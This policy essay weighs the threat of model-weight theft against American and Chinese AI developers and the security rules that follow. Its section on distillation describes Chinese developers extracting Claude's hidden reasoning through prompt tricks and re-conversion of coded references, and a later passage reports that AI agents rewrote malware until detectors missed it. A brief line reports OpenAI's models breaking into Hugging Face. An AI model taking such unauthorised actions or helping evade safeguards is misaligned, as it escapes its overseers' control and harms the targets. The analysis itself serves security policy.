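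The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes more than most Chinese developers do. It releases the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, which leaves little to steal except unfinished work. But OLMo is well behind the best models, and the institute does not depend on selling access to it.

Meta has tried both restricting its weights and publishing them. In February 2023 it gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. That July it published Llama 2 openly, so there were no secret weights to leak. By July 2026, according to Semafor, Mark Zuckerberg was promising "aggressive" prices for Meta's first premium AI. Selling access to its best model would give Meta a reason to guard its weights again.

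## On which side does the threat of theft fall more heavily?

Thieves have more reason to steal American model weights than Chinese ones, and most publicly known attempts to steal from AI developers have targeted American companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole weights from either side. But Chinese companies disclose much less about break-ins, and American intelligence has broken into at least one large Chinese technology company. The difference in danger is therefore probably smaller than it appears from the public record.

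### What each side has that the other wants

The best American models lead the best Chinese ones, probably by some months. Kimi K3's third place in the July rankings, behind two American models, is consistent with that. Some comparisons show a smaller gap, including Alibaba's own coding tests of Qwen4-Max, and one blogger, at ai.rud.is, considers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. But none of these comparisons includes unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which a thief would presumably want most.

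The value of stolen weights to a competitor depends largely on how far behind the competitor is. A Chinese developer six months behind would gain roughly six months by stealing the best American model. An American developer that stole a weaker Chinese model would gain almost no ability. It can also download many Chinese models legally, so it would only need to steal closed models, such as Qwen4-Max, and unreleased ones. Some American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

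The American government has other reasons to spy on Chinese developers. It would like to know how soon they will catch up, what they supply to the Chinese military and what weaknesses their products have. It would learn more about all three from internal test results and executives' emails than from model weights.

Chinese developers also hold customer data that would interest any intelligence service, and an American spy might well prefer a steady supply of their customers' conversations to Moonshot's next model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that accused seven Chinese developers of misusing Claude, describes what some of those customers typed. One Kimi user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of footage of one person, taken from an archive covering hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An engineer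 working for a large state-owned company revealed working passwords for several Chinese companies, and a DeepSeek user exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

### How a shortage of chips changes the motive

Jason Matheny, who heads RAND, argues that American limits on chip exports make model weights more attractive to steal. Training a leading model uses an enormous number of chips for weeks or months. A country that cannot buy enough chips can instead steal the finished model, which takes hardly any.

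Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the chips to run them. If models improve mainly by computing longer for each answer, a scenario that the philosopher Toby Ord considers, a thief short of chips can run only a few copies. The export controls that make training difficult would also limit the thief's use of a stolen model.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how much the thief wants to use the model. Let *C* be the chip time available to the thief, *T* the amount needed to train the model and *R* the amount needed to run it for the intended purpose. The thief needs *T* + *R* to train and run its own model, but only *R* to run a stolen one. Theft therefore makes the intended use possible only when *C* is at least *R* but less than *T* + *R*.

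Suppose the thief has 100,000 chip-months, training takes 80,000 and the intended use takes 40,000. The thief doesn't have enough for both, but stealing the weights removes the need to train and leaves enough for the intended use. If that use takes 150,000, the thief can carry out only part of it, even with the stolen weights.

A thief would need a great many chips to serve a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people or to run a large workforce of automated researchers, but an intelligence agency would need far fewer to run it for a few hundred hackers. A thief might also use the stolen model mainly to train another one. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second (an invented but plausible speed), 1,000 chips could generate 100 million answers of 5,000 tokens each in about six days. The thief would also see all of the model's reasoning, which developers try to hide from customers.

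Ord's argument therefore suggests that theft is less useful to a state that hopes to catch up across its whole economy, but it gives developers little reason to worry less about spies or distillers. A thief could also rent chips abroad, though the cloud company might notice whose model it was running.

American thieves have no comparable motive, because American companies can buy the best chips and train their own models. The chip shortage therefore raises the risk of theft only for American developers, although we can't tell from Matheny's argument by how much.

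### Attempts against American developers

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. Some weights had leaked by then, including those of Meta's first LLaMA model, but that leak began with someone who had legitimate access.

Attempts are better documented. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described a malicious email campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. That October OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had emailed its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help. An attachment would have given the attackers control of the employee's computer. OpenAI said its defences kept the messages out of employees' work inboxes. It is unclear whether the attackers wanted weights,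 know-how or something unrelated to AI development.

State attackers have had more success against companies that host models. Microsoft disclosed in early 2024 that a Russian group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read senior managers' email and then accessed some of its source code. There is no public sign that the group took any weights, but it got deep into a company with far more experience defending itself than most AI developers have.

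AI is also reducing the work such attacks require, which increases the threat to Chinese and American developers alike. Anthropic describes a hacking operation, consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations. The stolen material included the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. When a security product detected the hackers' malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until it no longer did. RAND's estimates of how many people an attack requires date from 2024 and may now be too high.

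American politicians sometimes describe AI theft as better established than it is. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that authoritarian regimes have "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In the quoted passage, Vance does not identify a stolen model. He might have meant distillation or stolen know-how, or he might have been relying on secret intelligence, so the passage adds little to the public evidence that model weights have been stolen.

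### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI company involved know-how. Linwei Ding, the engineer whose theft of chip documents Thiergart cites, joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

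Prosecutors said Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes program on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese start-up, which offered him a job as chief technology officer, and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand. The espionage charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of it, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

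On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding, who is appealing, must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

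After the August ruling, the case is weak evidence of a Chinese state operation but stronger evidence that American companies have trouble stopping insiders. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the uploads went on for about a year. A trained agent would presumably do better. Limits on outbound data might slow a thief who wants terabytes of weights, but they would hardly affect someone taking a thousand documents.

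### The distillation campaigns

Public evidence of copying is strongest for distillation, which takes neither weights nor secret files. Anthropic says it traced the following activity to Chinese developers with high confidence. An exchange is one request to Claude and its answer.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen on it |
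| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected customers, mainly users of coding tools |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
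| SenseTime | No figure | No dates | Bought other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers |
| MiniMax | No figure | No dates | Sold access to American models through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges |

The periods differ too much for a simple ranking. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, while DeepSeek averaged nearly 900,000 over two weeks. Not every exchange was used for training. Moonshot sent some requests to Claude just to answer its customers, and Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own research.

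The distillers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. A student model learns more from how the stronger model reached an answer than from the answer alone. Anthropic therefore gives customers a coded reference in place of Claude's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full text. Another developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

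The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. If that is right, China's closeness to the American frontier depends partly on continued access to American models.

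Some details in the advisory are puzzling. It says DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025 and used the data to help train R1 and V3. But its list of copied models starts with Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1. The list also includes GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, which kept the same names. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These oddities barely weaken the basic accusation, which Anthropic's much more detailed records support, but they are a reason to treat the claim about the "core" of Chinese strategy with some caution.

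Anthropic and the American agencies both have an interest in this account, so the other side's answers matter. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. It told the reviewers it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though its basic training data came from the web and might include text those models had written. This may well be true of the original R1, but it does not address the 2026 accusations about Claude.

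The Chinese regulator's reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot supports one part of Anthropic's account, that Chinese customers' data may have reached an American company. The inquiry is about leaked data, so it provides little evidence about whether the developers trained models on Claude's answers.

Chinese developers can be victims of distillation too. Nobody can count how often people distil their open-weight models, but developers accept much of this copying when they publish the weights.

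### Does blocking distillation encourage weight theft?

American developers are now making distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic's August risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, treats about 10,000 transcripts, 150 times fewer, as enough for a successful attack if they also produce a real improvement in the copying model. The remaining exchanges may be less useful for training, however, because Anthropic now summarises more of Claude's reasoning.

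These measures may also push thieves towards the weights, as Anthropic itself expects. Suppose a rival values what it can learn by distillation at $600 million and pays $100 million to get it, for a gain of $500 million. Stealing the weights would be worth $1 billion but cost $700 million, counting the risk of exposure, for a gain of $300 million. The rival distils. If new defences reduce the value of distillation to $150 million, its gain falls to $50 million and theft becomes the better choice, although theft itself has become no easier. (All these figures are invented.)

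The example assumes that the same organisation can use either method, but a company that can open thousands of fake accounts with stolen credit cards may not know how to break into a well-defended network. If it is blocked, it is also likely to try a less protected model before it tries another method. When safeguards on Anthropic's Fable hampered Z.ai's attempt to copy the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic saw Z.ai's staff switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American developer.

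Blocking distillation would lead to serious attempts to steal model weights mainly if a government did the stealing and passed the weights on to its companies. American prosecutors say China has done something like this before. In 2018 they charged two hackers working with the Ministry of State Security with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies. In 2022 an American court sentenced Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same ministry, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets. Xu had invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China, all expenses paid, and then asked for more and more technical detail.

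Anthropic's argument is plausible, and it applies most strongly to closed American models, which Chinese companies have been copying on a large scale. But there is no public evidence yet that any distiller, or any government acting for one, has turned to stealing weights as a result.

### Attacks on Chinese companies

DeepSeek reported "large-scale malicious attacks" in late January 2025, as its app became one of the most popular in the world, and temporarily limited new registrations. Researchers at QAX, a Chinese security company, described floods of traffic meant to overwhelm DeepSeek's servers and password-guessing attempts that came from internet addresses in the United States. Of the two, only password guessing could lead to theft of DeepSeek's models. Attackers everywhere rent or hijack American computers, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible. DeepSeek has not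 reported losing any model weights.

Beijing's accusations against American intelligence are more serious. In December 2024 China's national computer emergency centre said that attackers it suspected of working for American intelligence had broken into a Chinese research institute for advanced materials and a large Chinese energy and digital technology company, and had stolen large amounts of commercial secrets. Less than a year later the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's national time. The minister's warning about foreign agencies and trade secrets followed in September 2026.

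None of these statements identifies an AI developer that lost its weights, and Beijing has published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check them. It also has a political reason to make such accusations, particularly when Washington is making similar ones. But the accusations are plausible, since the United States has done this kind of thing before.

The clearest case is Huawei. In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at the company's headquarters. The agency read executives' email and obtained the secret source code of some Huawei products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. Source code is the most useful form of a technology company's know-how,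 so this theft was more successful than any in the public record against OpenAI or Anthropic.

American agencies may collect foreign trade secrets for national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. A presidential directive set this rule in 2014, and an executive order repeated it in 2022. If the agencies keep to it, a Chinese developer is less likely to see its methods turn up in a competitor's product, which reduces its commercial loss. The rule doesn't make a break-in any less likely. It also protects Chinese developers less as AI becomes a military technology, because almost anything about a leading model could then count as a matter of national security.

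American intelligence agencies recruit people as well as hack computers. In 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin on how to contact it securely, and in May 2025 it released videos encouraging Chinese officials to do so. An engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba could use the same channels, although the videos were not aimed at AI engineers. Neither government would announce how many engineers have done so.

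### What the silence proves

A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does find out may do so by luck. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had been using Mythos Preview without permission, and that the access had by then been open for several weeks. The Huawei operation became public because Snowden leaked documents, not because Huawei disclosed it.

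Once a developer discovers a theft, American rules are more likely than Chinese ones to make the theft public. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have generally had to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is significant. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security, which might well apply to stolen frontier weights. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report a major incident to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure.

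This difference affects how much we can infer from the lack of known thefts. Suppose thieves had stolen weights three times from each side, and each theft had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public in the United States but only 5 per cent in China. The chance that none became public would be 34 per cent for the thefts from American developers and 86 per cent for those from Chinese developers. With these invented figures, the lack of known thefts is modest evidence that American developers have not lost weights repeatedly, but hardly any evidence about Chinese developers.

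The judgement about motive depends least on disclosure. A thief would gain more from American developers' weights because their models are stronger and closed, and their rivals are short of chips. This judgement seems fairly secure for now, but it would weaken if Chinese developers caught up and followed Alibaba in withholding their best models. The motives for spying in general, including on plans, customers and military links, are much more even between the two countries.

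American developers have also been the targets of more known attempts, far more if distillation counts. It is harder to judge how much of that gap is real, because no Chinese developer has published anything like Anthropic's long report on the campaigns against it, to which American agencies and courts have added details. American intelligence spent years inside Huawei's network, so it has probably taken an interest in DeepSeek too.

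Publicly known successes include large-scale distillation of American models, the loss of know-how from Google, and, on the Chinese side, the theft of Huawei's source code. No state is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights from either country's developers. American developers probably face the heavier threat to their weights, but that conclusion is based mainly on what thieves would gain. The known thefts are too few, and depend too much on who chose to disclose them, to show how much heavier the threat is.

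## How do the two burdens compare, and what follows for American security rules?

An American developer of closed models probably faces higher security costs in dollars than a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. Relative to company size, it is much less certain which developer bears the larger burden, and it can be the Chinese developer if it keeps its best model private. Neither comparison settles how strict American rules should be. The American burden is heavy largely because the models are valuable, and lighter rules would leave them easier to steal.

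### One scale for both countries

The parts of the burden and the state's contribution fit into one sum:

*B* = *S* + *dR* + *pL* − *G*

- *B* is the developer's security burden for a year.
- *S* is all spending on its security, whoever pays.
- *d* is the share of research output lost to controls and limits on staff, and *R* is the yearly value of the research.
- *p* is the chance of a theft in a given year, and *L* is the developer's loss if it happens.
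- *G* is the part of *S* that the state pays.

Exit restrictions raise *d* if they drive researchers away and *S* if the company pays people more to accept them, so they have no term of their own. Dividing *B* by *R* lets us compare large and small companies.

All the figures below are invented, and the money is in billions of dollars.

| | American closed developer | Chinese open-weight developer | The same Chinese developer with its best model closed |
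|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *d* | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| *R* | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| *p* | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| *L* | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| *G* | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *B* | 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| *B* as a share of *R* | 15% | 5% | 23% |

The American developer spends $1 billion on security, loses $1 billion of research and has an expected loss of $1 billion from theft. The Chinese state pays its developer's whole security bill, leaving the developer with $90 million of lost research and $60 million of expected loss from theft. When that developer stops publishing its best model, a theft costs it ten times as much, and its expected loss rises to $600 million.

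A sensible company would respond by buying more protection. If an extra $100 million a year halved the chance of theft, the Chinese developer's burden would fall from $690 million to $490 million. That is 16 per cent of its research spending, still slightly more than the American company's 15 per cent.

### Which inputs decide the order

The American developer bears the larger burden in dollars, and it would take a large change in the estimates to reverse that. With the other Chinese figures unchanged, a theft would have to cost the Chinese developer nearly $10 billion for the two burdens to be equal.

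The ranking of the two companies' burdens relative to research could easily change. The burdens become equal if the Chinese developer's loss from a theft reaches $1.2 billion, or if controls and exit restrictions reduce its research by 13 per cent instead of 3. Alibaba already withholds the weights of Qwen4-Max, so at least one Chinese company may be close to the situation in the last column of the table.

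The state's contribution matters little. Without it, the open-weight developer's burden would rise from 5 per cent to just under 7. Secret help from the state would not change the burden much, because it adds the same amount to *S* and to *G*. It could still lower the chance of theft, which would be worth much more to a closed developer. Cutting *p* from 30 to 10 per cent would save the Chinese company $40 million a year if it publishes its weights and $400 million if it does not.

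The next table doubles one input at a time, starting from burdens of 15 per cent for the American developer and 5 per cent for the Chinese open-weight one.

| Input doubled | American burden | Chinese burden | Public evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 20% | 7%, if the company pays the increase | No full security budget from either country |
| *d* | 20% | 8% | Expert opinion; no published measurement |
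| *p* | 20% | 7% | Outside ratings of two American companies; no known state theft of frontier weights |
| *L* | 20% | 7% | Old estimates of training costs, which set only a rough lower limit |
| *R* | 10% | 4% | Reports of total investment, mostly American |

The best-supported judgement is that *L* is larger for American developers, because their models are stronger and closed. Everything else is close to guesswork, and the lack of evidence on *d* may matter most, because *d* multiplies the largest number in the sum.

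The formula also leaves out some real costs. It omits the revenue a developer gives up by publishing its weights, and it counts a researcher's loss of freedom only if the researcher quits or demands more pay. It also omits the harm a stolen model does to everyone except the developer, which matters most for policy.

### Why a company may buy too little protection

If the American developer in the example moved to SL4, its security spending would double to $2 billion, its lost research would rise from 5 to 8 per cent, and the chance of theft would fall from 10 to 3 per cent. Its burden would rise from $3 billion to $3.9 billion a year, so a company that considered only its own costs would not make the move.

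Suppose a theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people. The measure would cut the expected harm to them from $2 billion a year to $600 million. The country as a whole would gain $1.4 billion from a measure that costs the company $900 million, so it is worth taking, but the company still declines it.

A government can close this gap by requiring the protection, paying for it, or making the company liable for the harm. With these figures, liability alone would lead the company to upgrade only if it expected to pay for about two-thirds of the harm to others. Courts would struggle to impose that much liability when the thief is a foreign intelligence service and nobody can trace the attack to the stolen model.

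### The argument that rules would handicap American companies

The main opponents of new AI rules in Washington point to China. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said that making AI safe was a corporate responsibility. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also held companies responsible and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

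In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours light rules that address the central concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono adds that stricter rules would have to survive a presidential veto.

These arguments are about AI rules in general, including proposals meant to slow development, and none is specifically about protecting weights. A security rule slows development only as a side effect, and how much depends on *d*. In the example, the move to SL4 costs $1.6 billion a year in spending and lost research, or 8 per cent of the research budget. A Chinese competitor under no such rule would avoid that cost, which would put the American developer at a real disadvantage. If the controls caused no additional loss of research, the cost would be 5 per cent of the budget.

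Even supporters of stronger security, such as Brianna Rosen, accept that there is a price. The disagreement is about whether it is worth paying.

### The argument for a legal duty

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thinks the law should make the companies do much more. Anthropic also wants a legal duty, at least on paper. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, from June, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a developer would have to:

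- run a security programme that covers weights, training systems and partners' access, and that protects against both outsiders and insiders;
- describe the programme publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request;
- arrange regular attempts to break into its own systems, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they revealed and whether it has fixed them;
- report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

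The last duty would help in estimating *p*, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws, so outsiders might still learn little.

Anthropic's framework calls for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" rather than a specific RAND level, which leaves the agency to decide how much is enough. This has some advantages, because experts disagree about what SL4 requires and a level written into law might soon be out of date. But a company could argue that its current programme is already proportionate. Anthropic lists penalties for missing evaluations, unpublished safety frameworks, unreported incidents and misleading statements, but none explicitly for weak security, so a company might comply fully with the law and remain near SL3.

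A law requiring SL4 would need inspectors with access to a developer's internal systems. If the inspectors lacked that access, a company could contest any fine by raising the objection Anthropic made to RAND's rating. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, takes an easier approach. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection.

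### Who should pay

Rosen wants the government to contribute intelligence and expertise. Similarly, under Anthropic's framework, government agencies would run trial break-ins themselves or jointly with developers as the field matures. Proposals for the government to pay developers' ordinary security bills are much rarer than proposals for such in-kind help.

In the example, if the government paid the American developer $900 million a year to move to SL4, the company would be no worse off than before and the public would avoid $1.4 billion in harm. A subsidy also directly addresses the complaint about China, because it raises *G* while leaving the protection in place.

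The objections to a subsidy are mostly practical. Anthropic already plans many security improvements, and a government that paid for those would get no extra security. A company that expects a subsidy next year has a reason to delay spending this year. Officials cannot see how much research a company loses to the controls, so it could exaggerate *d* to obtain more money. And many voters would dislike paying to guard the property of some of the world's most valuable companies. In-kind help avoids most of these problems, but it covers only part of the burden, probably not the largest part.

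### Why developers want rules that bind all of them

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each developer may therefore carry on even though all of them would prefer to slow down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been forced to pause its own training because its models broke into Hugging Face.

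Another reason for common rules on weight security is that a thief needs only one model. If three American developers have equally good models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. If one developer reaches SL4 and cuts its own chance to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 21 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to 9 per cent.

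The true benefit of one company acting alone may be even smaller, because a thief who finds one developer well defended can turn to another. Z.ai's staff did much the same when Anthropic's safeguards hindered their distillation. One company's spending on SL4 therefore protects the country rather poorly, even though it protects the company's own property quite well.

### SL4 in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

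Anthropic makes a related argument in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it plans to adopt as its models become more capable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do by itself and a second list, which includes SL4, of what it thinks every developer should have to do.

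According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives, and refers to SL4. It expects roughly the same level of security, plus customer monitoring, to be necessary for models that could help moderately resourced expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic still uses its less demanding ASL-3 standard for its own models.

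Anthropic's reason is competition. It warns in its policy that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The careful company would fall behind, and less careful ones would build the most powerful models.

Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing because Anthropic presents its industry-wide list as what is needed to keep people safe, so by Anthropic's own reasoning, a company that does less is not doing enough. He also points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that if Anthropic fails to meet the rules it recommends while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

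The reason applies better to a pause in development than to weight security. A company can keep training models, though more slowly, while it strengthens its defences. The benefit of having a careful company in the lead also depends on that company keeping its models to itself. If a thief takes the weights, someone who is not careful shares the lead.

Competition is still a fair explanation of why no developer has reached SL4 on its own. The three-company example suggests that an industry-wide recommendation is the right request, as long as someone eventually makes it a rule.

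### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. It omits weight security, which was in the June framework. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the rules would apply to all frontier companies and were received coldly outside Anthropic.

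The speed limit would add to the burden most directly. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

Such a wait would make weight security more important. The finished model would sit on the developer's servers for two or three months while the law barred the developer from using it for AI research. A foreign thief who copied it on the first day could start using it immediately. This head start would be worth more as models become more useful for AI research, so imposing the wait without better security could favour thieves.

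Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies to have access similar to an employee's, which would make each of them another possible insider threat. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators to protect whatever access they receive. Vetting and monitoring them would still add something to *S*.

Two other parts of the plan concern who pays for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer that failed to take reasonable care of its weights might then have to compensate the victims of a theft. In the formula, this adds some of the harm to others to *L*, which gives the company a stronger reason to invest in protection.

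According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to hold China back, including one on chip security. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that the lead is long enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Both positions assume that America keeps whatever lead it has, and neither would work if China could copy the best American model.

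### Sacks's objection

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules in their own favour. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the large companies may want rules to strengthen their position and keep out new competitors.

In an October post, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. He thought that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

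Sacks is right that this threshold is low for 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about twice as much computing. As computing gets cheaper, many ordinary companies will pass the threshold. But if the bill keeps the other half of Anthropic's June test, a start-up that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research would remain exempt.

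The more serious problem affects companies just above the line. Much of the cost of strong security is fixed, because an isolated network or a round-the-clock monitoring team costs nearly as much for a small developer as for a large one. If SL4 cost every company $1 billion a year, it would take 5 per cent of the research budget of the American developer in the example, but 100 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research. A uniform rule would therefore protect the largest developers from competition, intentionally or not.

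But the charge of capture explains only some of what Anthropic proposes. Anthropic does not meet SL4 either, so a law requiring it would impose a large, immediate cost on the company. A company seeking protection would also be unlikely to ask Congress to let states add stricter rules and to keep its liability intact. Even if the motive were entirely selfish, the weights would be just as vulnerable to theft. The practical remedy is to base the threshold on a model's capabilities and keep it up to date. Sacks's own remark about true frontier companies points in this direction, as does Anthropic's suggestion that an agency review the criteria every year.

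### Does a heavier burden justify lighter rules?

If American companies bear a heavier security burden because their models are more valuable, the difference alone does not make the burden unfair or justify lighter American rules. In the example, the American developer's burden is the lightest relative to what it would lose in a theft, at 30 per cent. The Chinese open-weight developer's burden is 75 per cent of its much smaller possible loss, and 35 per cent once it closes its best model.

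Most of the American burden also does not come from rules. Federal law does not require developers to reach any particular RAND level. Developers choose their own spending and controls, and the expected loss comes from theft. Congress therefore has few requirements to remove. It could only decline to add new ones, which would leave *p* unchanged.

Competition with China is the best argument for light security rules, but it can also support strict ones. A theft costs an American company money and also gives its model to the rival that light rules were supposed to help it beat. This is clearer when the comparison is in months of lead rather than dollars. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

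Anthropic's six-week delay is between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of work. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only 2 to 3 days, a reduction of less than two points would be enough. A theft would probably not erase the entire lead, because the thief would still lack chips and know-how. If it erased half, both thresholds would double.

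The same figures show the limits of a rule that applies only to Americans. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of one company's lead over its domestic rivals. A rule that binds all American developers prevents that loss, but they still lose ground to China, and the thefts the rule prevents have to justify that.

Lighter rules make sense in some cases. A rule that produces paperwork without making theft harder raises *S* and *d* but does not lower *p*, and companies are right to resist it. Strict protection is also wasted on a model that is no better than one anyone can download. When a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model as good as last year's Claude, a thief has little reason to steal that version of Claude, and Anthropic should be free to guard it less closely. If the strictness of the rules depended on how far a closed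 model was ahead of the best open-weight one, the rules would loosen automatically as Chinese developers caught up, and the cost would be concentrated on the few models that a foreign state would most like to have.
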